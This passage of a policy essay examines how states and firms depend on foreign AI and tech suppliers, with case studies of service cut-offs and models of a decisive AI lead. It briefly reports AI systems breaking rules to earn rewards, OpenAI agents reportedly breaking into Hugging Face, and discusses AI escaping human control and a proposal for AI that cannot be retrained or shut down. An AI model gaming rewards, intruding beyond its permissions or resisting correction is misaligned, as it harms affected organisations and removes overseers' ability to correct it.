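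The difference between autonomy and resilience greatly affects cost. Suppose American closed models are worth £1 billion a month to Britain, and open-weight models could provide 80% of this value. If Britain lost access to the American models and had no reserve, it would lose £1 billion a month for the six months it took to switch. A reserve of stored models, working machines and trained staff would let it switch at once and reduce the loss to £200 million a month.

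| Imaginary losses from a cut-off, £ million | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reserve | 1,000 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| With a reserve | 200 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Saved by the reserve | 800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

The reserve saves nothing more after six months, because by then the unprepared country has also switched. Only a domestic replacement as good as the American models would save the remaining £200 million a month, or £2.4 billion a year. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, or about £6 billion a year over five years, excluding the cost of training a model. Replacing the supplier would therefore cost more than it saved, even if the cut-off were permanent.

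A replacement might become worth building if AI became much more valuable. At a value of £5 billion a month, the remaining loss would be £12 billion a year. A replacement may already be worth building for a bank's security team, because open-weight models are a poor substitute there.

Even a temporary reserve improves a country's bargaining position. Without one, a government faces its heaviest losses in the first weeks of a dispute, when the supplier's demand is most urgent. A reserve lets the government refuse at first and wait while the supplier loses customers and the supplier's own allies complain. In a long dispute the government would still want a deal, but it would have time to look for another supplier, as Serbia did in 1906.

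Stored weights are of little use if nobody has practised using them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries. They also recommend keeping an open-weight model as a fallback and regularly testing the switch to it. A tax office could test the switch by running on the fallback alone for one day each quarter.

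## Technology firms as dominant powers

A technology firm can stop serving a customer for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. A government gave such an order in June 2026. SpaceX, Microsoft and the satellite company Planet Labs have each withheld a service from an army, a court or the press, and AI developers have withheld service from other firms that build on their models. A tax office that has practised using its fallback model is ready for a cut-off whether a government or a firm decides on it.

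A firm has no troops, and its power over a customer rests on a contract and on technical control of the service. The contract usually lets the firm suspend anyone who breaks its terms, and technical control lets it do so within minutes. The firm's managers answer to shareholders and to their home government, and a ministry in another country has no vote over either. But unlike Korea, which could not move away from China, the ministry can sometimes switch to a competitor.

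Philosophers disagree about how much the freedom to leave is worth. In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit argued that workers who can easily find another job are not at any employer's mercy. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson compares this kind of argument to the claim that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. For users of technology, the value of being able to leave depends largely on how hard it is to switch suppliers and whether the next supplier answers to the same government.

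### Starlink off Crimea

As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to share targets and fly drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent drone boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) stated that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area. He said he had refused an urgent request to switch it on because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson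 accepted the correction and explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea.

According to the corrected account, Musk refused to provide a new service and did not cut an existing one. This difference is important to people who think that only interference takes away freedom, but it matters less on Pettit's view, because either way one businessman could decide how far a navy could send its boats. Musk also said that American sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to do so.

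In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to shut off Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance. Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

Ukraine's only recourse at the time was to plead with Musk. Governments and other donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85% of the terminals in Ukraine, according to SpaceX figures that CNN published in October 2022, but this had not given them control over the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract. The contract gave Ukraine some protection from Musk's changes of mind but made it more dependent on Washington. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised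 the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it refused a deal on its minerals. Musk called the report false.

### Microsoft, a court and an army

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to provide Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

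Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft did not deny that Khan had lost his account, but told The New York Times that it had consulted the court about the decision. It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him. Either way, Trump's decision was the one that mattered, because Microsoft risked penalties if it kept serving Khan. Microsoft also said it had since changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four judges whom Washington sanctioned in June.

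Khan could replace his email address in a day, but the court needed much longer to replace the software on its staff's computers. That October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would switch to openDesk, an open-source package that a German state-owned company maintains.

Microsoft itself decided to withdraw some services from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls, some of them in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. A review it had commissioned earlier that year had found no evidence of a breach, but the company could not see everything its customers did. After the article, it opened a second review and checked its own business records, without reading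 the unit's files. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The rest of the Israeli military remained a customer.

According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft's decision therefore probably ended its own part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded had no contract with Microsoft under which they could complain. They depended on journalists and on Microsoft employees who had protested for months.

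Israel had protected itself better in an earlier contract with Google and Amazon, which it chose in 2021 for a government cloud project called Nimbus. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the agreement forbids both companies from restricting Israel's use of the service, even if Israel breaks their usual terms. Few customers have enough bargaining power to get such a clause. The clause also shows that a firm's restraint towards a dependent state can leave other people less protected from that state.

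### Planet Labs and the war in Iran

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land every day. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, newspapers used its pictures to show damage to American bases, and to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people. On 6 March Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf by four days, and five days later it lengthened the delay to two weeks and added Iran. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that the company feared Iran would use the pictures to target American and allied forces.

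On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict area indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. Compliance was voluntary. Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a federal licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. CJR notes that the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the one commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in detail.

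A voluntary request was probably better for the government than an order. Since 2020, the rules have required restrictions to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, and a customer could have argued that an indefinite blackout of a whole region broke both limits. When a company agrees to a request, its customers have no order to challenge. Besides its licence, Planet also had a commercial reason to agree, because defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business.

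The security argument was reasonable at first. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassment was the reason for the longer ban. No evidence has emerged that Iran used American commercial images, and Iran had other sources.

Planet's customers could ask for individual pictures, which the company released case by case. They could also get images from Airbus in France or from the EU's Copernicus programme, whose images are free but less detailed. Reporters at The Washington Post checked satellite pictures that Iran had published against older Planet images and found damage to 217 structures at American military sites. But they could not check the damage as precisely as new Planet pictures would have allowed. Investigators also lost the daily coverage that had helped them notice events nobody had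 reported.

In early July Planet reopened its archive of about 250,000 images of Iran taken from 9 March onwards, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a BBC report, adds that restrictions remained on images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. Users therefore got most of the record of the war in Iran, but up to four months late.

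### Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service through distillation. OpenAI also wanted tighter control over who used Astra, its upcoming model with dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of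 owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. This works only if enough customers follow the supplier. If OpenAI earned $4 a month from a developer who used its models through Cursor and $12 from one who used Codex, cutting off 100 developers would lose it $400 a month, and 34 of them would have to switch to Codex to make up the loss. OpenAI would lose money if fewer switched because the rest selected Anthropic's Claude in Cursor's menu.

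Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could keep using the models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists several functions that this would not restore, including autocomplete and background agents.

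On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

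OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power. If the new protections are as strong as OpenAI says, the threat to leave got OpenAI what it had asked for in August. The companies have published too little about the protections for outsiders to judge how strong they are.

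Anthropic had treated Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, more abruptly the year before. In spring 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced on 3 June that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to save it for lasting partners.

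| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the purchase | Reported, never completed | Completed two weeks before |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
| Newest models | No direct access to Claude 4 at its launch | None until the new agreement |
| Other ways to the same models | Users' own accounts, other cloud providers | Users' own accounts, for some functions |
| How it ended | Supply returned in July, after Cognition bought Windsurf | New agreement 96 days after the notice |

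Windsurf lost its supply because of who was expected to buy it. Its conduct and its contract seem to have mattered little. The sale never happened. Instead, Google hired Mohan in July, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought what remained of the company.

### What holds a firm back

Competition restrained the firms most where customers could change supplier quickly. Cursor's users could switch to Claude with one click, which weakened OpenAI's threat and may have helped to end it. Ukraine had nothing comparable to Starlink in 2022, so Musk risked little business by refusing its request. A firm with a lasting lead over all its rivals would risk equally little by refusing any customer.

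Rivals can also restrain each other by trading. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power and Google pays $920 million. Anthropic therefore depends on the owner of a program that sells Claude, and SpaceX would lose a very large customer if it shut Anthropic out. Smaller firms have less to bargain with. Reflection, a start-up aiming to build American open-weight models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. A ministry hoping that Reflection will free it from closed models is therefore relying on a developer that could lose its chips within about three months.

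Contracts mostly gave firms more time to adjust. Cursor's contract gave it eleven weeks, while Windsurf had a few days to find new suppliers. A contract can be more useful when the customer can go to court. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Nayara was not in conflict with Indian law, and Microsoft would not want to risk its large business in India.

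Microsoft acted in both of its other cases because it feared for its reputation, but only after journalists had found out about them. Musk seems to have worried much less about his reputation. He controls SpaceX, so shareholders who dislike his decisions can do little about them. Planet disappointed the reporters who had made it well known, but its government contracts were worth more to it.

Usage policies restrain customers more than they restrain the firms that write them. Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance only after The Guardian gave it evidence that the company had not found on its own. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had restricted Ukraine's use of it for controlling drones. Ukraine had by then been using Starlink in combat for a year. Published terms let outsiders see when a firm departs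 from them. But most terms allow the firm to change them, and none of the firms in these cases let an independent body decide whether a customer had broken them.

Competition law played no visible part. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, with a narrow exception, from a 1985 case about ski passes, for a monopolist that drops a profitable arrangement to harm a rival. OpenAI has no monopoly on coding models and could cite broken contracts as its reason. The EU's classic test, from the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, requires the refused service to be indispensable, which is hard to argue when it accounts for 5% of a program's traffic. In February 2025, in a case about Google's software for cars, the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. A developer's service for supplying models to other firms looks like such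 a platform, so the ruling might help a future company in Cursor's position if its supplier dominates the market for models.

### Two powers at once

A foreign customer of an American firm can lose its service if either the firm or the US government decides to end it. Suppose each decides independently and has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The customer then has a nearly 10% chance of losing the service. If it signs up with three American firms, the chance that all three drop it for their own reasons falls to about one in 8,000. The chance of a government cutoff stays at 5%, because one order or request can reach all three. Planet's customers were in this position in April 2026. Vantor, its main American competitor, said it had received no explicit request but also stopped its occasional releases of pictures from the Gulf.

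Firms give way to their government because they depend on it. SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and earns billions from military and space contracts. Planet needs a licence for its satellite imaging. Because the government can renew or withhold these licences and contracts, firms often comply without being ordered to.

Technology firms and their home governments sometimes check each other. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court took its side in 2016. But in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the Cloud Act, which covers data stored abroad, and the 2016 ruling no longer stood. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise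 has some value, because a lawsuit can delay an order or expose weak reasons for it, but Congress could change the law again.

A home government can also narrow its own firms' exit options. Cursor built one of its coding models on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* cites a congressional report of November 2026, which says Cursor told House committees that it would explore giving up such models. OpenAI had planned to cut Cursor off that same month. Cursor users in countries such as Brazil had no say in either decision.

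Some foreign governments still judge an American supplier worth the risk. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that Germany is the first civil government to buy dedicated use of the company's satellites, with the data stored on European servers. Germany can keep the images it has already received, but it still depends on Planet for new ones, and the company's American licence allows the US government to order it to withhold them.

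## If one state or firm gained a decisive lead

A decisive lead is an advantage so large that no other state or firm, or coalition of them, could stop its holder from getting its way. Nobody has such a lead today, and perhaps nobody ever will. Most users of AI in 2026 have an alternative to their supplier, even if it is a weaker model or a slower chip, just as Germany could still buy satellite images from Airbus if Planet Labs stopped providing them. A decisive lead would remove those alternatives. Dominant powers have often held back because they needed something or feared someone, and a power with a decisive lead might have neither reason for restraint.

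### From a small lead to a decisive one

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved machine, which could then build a better one, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Writers on AI call the likely result superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task.

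*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage grows until it can defeat everyone else. The paper predicts that unless the superpowers agree to stop, they will race, with one of three results: one of them dominates the world, the losing side starts a war, or people lose control of the AI.

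One state can win in this way only if AI speeds up its own development, the leader widens its lead, and its rivals neither catch up nor join forces in time. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

AI already writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI has long been part of such feedback loops. But acceleration would be self-sustaining only if AI alone made progress faster and faster, without more researchers or chips. Even automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

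Economists often describe the process with an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines:

yearly growth in A = k × Aʳ

A measures how capable the AI is, or how efficiently it uses its chips, and k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one recent model r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add once they start duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With invented values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.2 and there is an explosion, but raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.8 and prevents it.

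Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. But an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. This takes seconds if the AI only rewrites the software around a model, months if it trains a better model, and decades if it needs a successor to today's chip-printing machines. If each round takes some minimum time, the curve can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are. Ord finds it plausible that growth will instead speed up to a much faster steady rate and later level off. Chips, training data or the models' basic design could each set the ceiling. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also lists compute shortages among the obstacles critics have proposed.

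Epoch AI's capabilities index has been climbing at a steady rate, but this is only weak evidence that no explosion in AI capabilities is under way. Ord warns that the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. For example, chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the usual rating scale, while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

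### Would the leader pull away?

Faster progress makes a given delay a greater disadvantage, as it would for a rival that followed exactly the leader's path four months behind. The best open-weight models trailed by about that much in 2026.

| Time AI takes to double in efficiency | Leader's advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
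| No further growth | None |

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts the recent pace of software progress at roughly six months, and reports that some researchers think one or two months is plausible once AI does the research. If progress then levelled off, the rival would catch up four months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, for example to disable the rival's data centres, or find another way to make it last.

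Sytsma, of the research organisation RAND, simulated 4,000 contests between a leading economy and a follower. The leader begins with a temporary advantage in technology, in putting AI to use and in hardware, and each advantage can increase the others. About a fifth of the simulations had conditions in which the two economies returned to parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from deliberately wide ranges. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. In nearly all of the remaining 4%, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in more hardware, so an economic lead could become very large without an intelligence explosion.

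Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. The model leaves out alliances and political reactions, and it assumes that AI can completely replace human workers. Sytsma also stresses that a vast economic lead does not by itself enable a state to coerce others.

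### Could the others combine in time?

Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster than their enemies could organise, and all lost once they slowed down. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses these cases to argue that speed matters more than size. A power becomes unstoppable only if it crosses a threshold, which the essay calls escape velocity, before others can recognise the threat, overcome their quarrels and act. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame their quarrels in time to stop Hitler. A transition to superintelligence that took ten years would give rivals far more time than one that took a few months.

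The essay finds early signs of such resistance to Anthropic in 2026, when Meta started a price war and the largest AI companies backed open-weight models. Both moves had commercial motives, so they are weak evidence that the companies would unite against a real threat. The June order is better evidence that a government can stop a firm, but no one could give the US government such an order.

One reader of the essay replied that copies of the same AI could work together much better than different people or AIs from different companies can. Organisations have usually become harder to manage as they grew, which has limited how much one government or company could control. If AI removed that limit, the leader might also coordinate better than any coalition against it.

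A rival might attack a state or firm that was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also give reasons why this might not happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop an AI programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. But the danger would increase if a rival could see an intelligence explosion happening.

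Nuclear weapons could also protect states that had fallen far behind. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Others cited by Rendall and colleagues expect that no advantage would last because spies would steal it. If either view is right, a state could be far ahead in AI and still have to fear China, Russia or even Britain.

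### Winning the race without ruling the world

Even a state with a large military lead may struggle to make others obey. In 1998, when the United States had no serious rival, it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. It fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. China relied on Soviet aid and experts in the 1950s but still broke with Moscow, and it tested its own nuclear bomb in 1964. Critics of the AI race conclude that winning it would not necessarily bring hegemony. A hegemon also needs trade, institutions that others accept and allies who want its protection, and a frightening lead could drive allies away.

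This gives a superpower good reason to expect less from victory, but it should not reassure dependent states much. The United States left Afghanistan because controlling it took more than Americans were willing to give. If AI made it easy to watch a population and suppress a revolt, a future government might stay. The critics are also describing hegemony, which depends partly on consent. A leader that could not win consent might use force instead, and so move towards empire.

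### What a leader would gain from restraint

A state that gained a decisive lead would dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense, even if it never used its power. Whether it would benefit from using that power is a separate question. The following model is an invented illustration, not an estimate from any published work.

If the leader shows restraint, it gets v, the value of what its dependents give willingly, such as goods, labour and diplomatic support. If it uses its power, it can take things worth e. But it then has to pay k for control, and it risks losing L if its dependents escape or revolt, which has a probability of p:

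gain from restraint = v

gain from active domination = e − k − pL

| Imaginary leader | v | e | k | p | L | Restraint | Active domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its dependents | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Needs them, but control is cheap and escape impossible | 10 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Self-sufficient, wants something they have | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 2.5 |
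| Self-sufficient, wants almost nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |

A leader that needs its dependents gets a payoff of 10 from leaving them alone and 4 from dominating them. Domination would be the better choice only if the leader could take more than 20 from them. For a self-sufficient leader that can no longer lose its dependents, the threshold falls to 1.5. Self-sufficiency therefore removes both a reason to dominate and a reason for restraint. Whether the leader dominates then depends on whether the dependents have anything it still wants, as Korea did once China saw it as a route for an enemy. A leader in AI might, for example, want to stop its dependents from building a rival system.

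The leader's incentive for restraint can also disappear while it still needs its dependents. If better surveillance alone cut the cost of control from 6 to 0.5, domination would yield 9.5, slightly less than restraint. If escape and revolt became impossible but the cost of control stayed at 6, domination would yield 8. With both changes, domination would yield 13.5, more than restraint. A state worried about its patron should therefore consider its exit options as well as its usefulness to the patron.

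A nuclear-armed dependent would raise L, the amount the leader could lose. If L were 20,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss would give the leader an expected loss of 20, enough to wipe out any gain in the table.

The model leaves out conscience, law and voters, which could be decisive when the leader has little to gain. If public disgust at bullying a small country lowered the self-sufficient leader's payoff by 2, it would gain only 0.5 by taking things worth 3, and restraint would be the better choice.

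### The bandit who stays

In "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why Chinese villagers in the 1920s might have preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who came and went. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A warlord who expects to stay takes only part of the harvest so that people keep planting, and he pays to protect them. Olson called the warlord's stake in the villagers' output an encompassing interest.

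Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. It can take everything at once, worth S, and then only s a year from people who no longer have much reason to work. Or it can take a moderate tax, T, every year. Let δ be the present value of one unit that it will receive next year. Taxing is better if

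δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, δ must be at least 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a condition easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. If people could flee to a rival AI, the threat of losing them would also restrain the superintelligence.

A human government may be less patient. Olson thought that a ruler who did not expect to last would behave like a roving bandit, taking all he could at once. A president with two years left in office may not care how much a dependent state such as Portugal will produce in twenty years.

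The argument also assumes that output depends on people's willingness to work. If machines did most of the work, production would fall less after a seizure. If s rose from 5 to 25, the leader would prefer taxing only if it valued a unit next year at 0.93 or more of a unit today. If s reached 30, the same as the tax, the leader would prefer seizure however patient it was.

Thompson argues that even if a superintelligence were better than people at everything, it would gain by leaving simple work to them, because its time would be worth more on hard problems. Economists use this theory, called comparative advantage, to explain why a rich country trades with a poor one. But it does not guarantee that people's work would be worth more than the land and energy they use. Farmers could have kept their horses for light work after buying tractors, but feed and pasture cost money. The number of horses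 and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then offer it something to stop, and they would offer more if the harm were worse, but they would still need to have something it wanted. The encompassing interest therefore protects others most while the leader depends on them, which is also when they have other ways to bargain.

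### Betting on a patron

Smaller states could support one superpower and hope that it wins and treats them well. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and describes it as a poor bet. The patron would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war and then respect its supporters' sovereignty. If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. Even then, according to the authors' summary, a supporter would have "absolutely no recourse" against whatever the winner did.

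A state that stayed neutral would have no more recourse than one that had picked a side. If the United States gained a decisive lead, it could treat neutral countries and allies however it liked, and it might treat allies better out of gratitude or habit. The lack of recourse is therefore a stronger argument for preventing anyone from gaining such a lead than for staying neutral.

The bet also looks different if a race is not inevitable. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interests, depending partly on how much the winner would gain and how uncertain the outcome is. A state that gives its patron chips, land and diplomatic support may make a moratorium less likely, because the patron has more hope of winning alone.

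Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow an AI race by withholding their parts of the supply chain, but the paper on the Vassal's Wager predicts that the superpowers would build domestic replacements within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten retaliation, but they would have to say which step in AI research would justify a nuclear war, and the paper says they probably could not draw that line clearly enough to be believed.

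### Whose promise would it be?

In all these arguments, the leader is a single decision-maker. Another reader of the LessWrong essay doubted that a country would hold the power. If the transition were fast, he expected the AI itself to hold it, or failing that its developer, rather than the developer's home government.

The value of a guarantee depends on who controls the AI. An ally with a promise from Washington would need Washington to keep control of the developer. A ministry with a contract from the developer would need the developer to resist government orders, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. Neither agreement would help if the AI stopped obeying people. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence might itself rule a new world hierarchy. They say AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training or tests, and cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's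 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even if people stayed in control and the leader had promised restraint while it still needed allies, it would no longer need them after gaining a decisive lead and could break the promise with little harm to itself. Ikenberry's answer for 1945 was to bind the leader through institutions, but those worked partly because leaving them was slow and damaging. If a state no longer feared the consequences of leaving a treaty, its compliance would depend mainly on its government's conscience and its voters.

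### AI that refuses to crush other states

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a plan meant to make the promise hold after the United States stops needing allies. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and wants countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to bargain while the United States still needs their help to beat China. He thinks they should demand access to frontier models on equal terms and be ready to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if they don't get it.

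Davidson hopes that access to AI alone might keep dependent states prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled people, trusted brands and suppliers to produce anything of value, and most of these are outside the United States. Developers of earlier general-purpose technologies often kept only a small share of the gains, and competition between AI companies could hold prices down. This part of the plan requires several competing AI companies, so a firm with a decisive lead could defeat it by charging whatever it liked.

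He suggests that allies strengthen their position by building secure data centres for American developers, buying shares in them and using their models widely. Much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Using the models widely is a risky way to gain influence, since it also increases what allies would lose if Washington cut them off. Turning to China would be just as risky, because Washington could respond by withholding parts and protection, and Beijing could later do the same.

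The more original part of the plan is that, if the allies fall behind anyway, they should get the United States to train its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than its allies. In the optimistic case, Davidson thinks the Americans would give up little, because they do not much want to seize other countries, and they would gain cooperation and security in return.

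Davidson raises serious objections to his own idea. The commitment would bind the United States only if no future government could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres, which he calls "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". If Americans could still correct mistakes in what the AI had been taught, they could also remove its refusal, so a binding commitment would leave those mistakes beyond repair. Checking the training would not be enough for the allies either. They would have to know that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower the AI that protected them, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

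Even if the superintelligence refused to attack other countries, they would still depend on Washington, which could cut off access by letter, as it did in June 2026. Davidson mentions a stronger version, in which the superintelligence would also make sure that other countries kept equal access. That would protect a Portuguese hospital's supply, but it would take another decision away from the American government, which would presumably be less willing to agree.

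Davidson expects any real handover to be gradual, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control. He also expects the allies' influence to shrink as the American lead grows, so he wants them to start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI inside the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.
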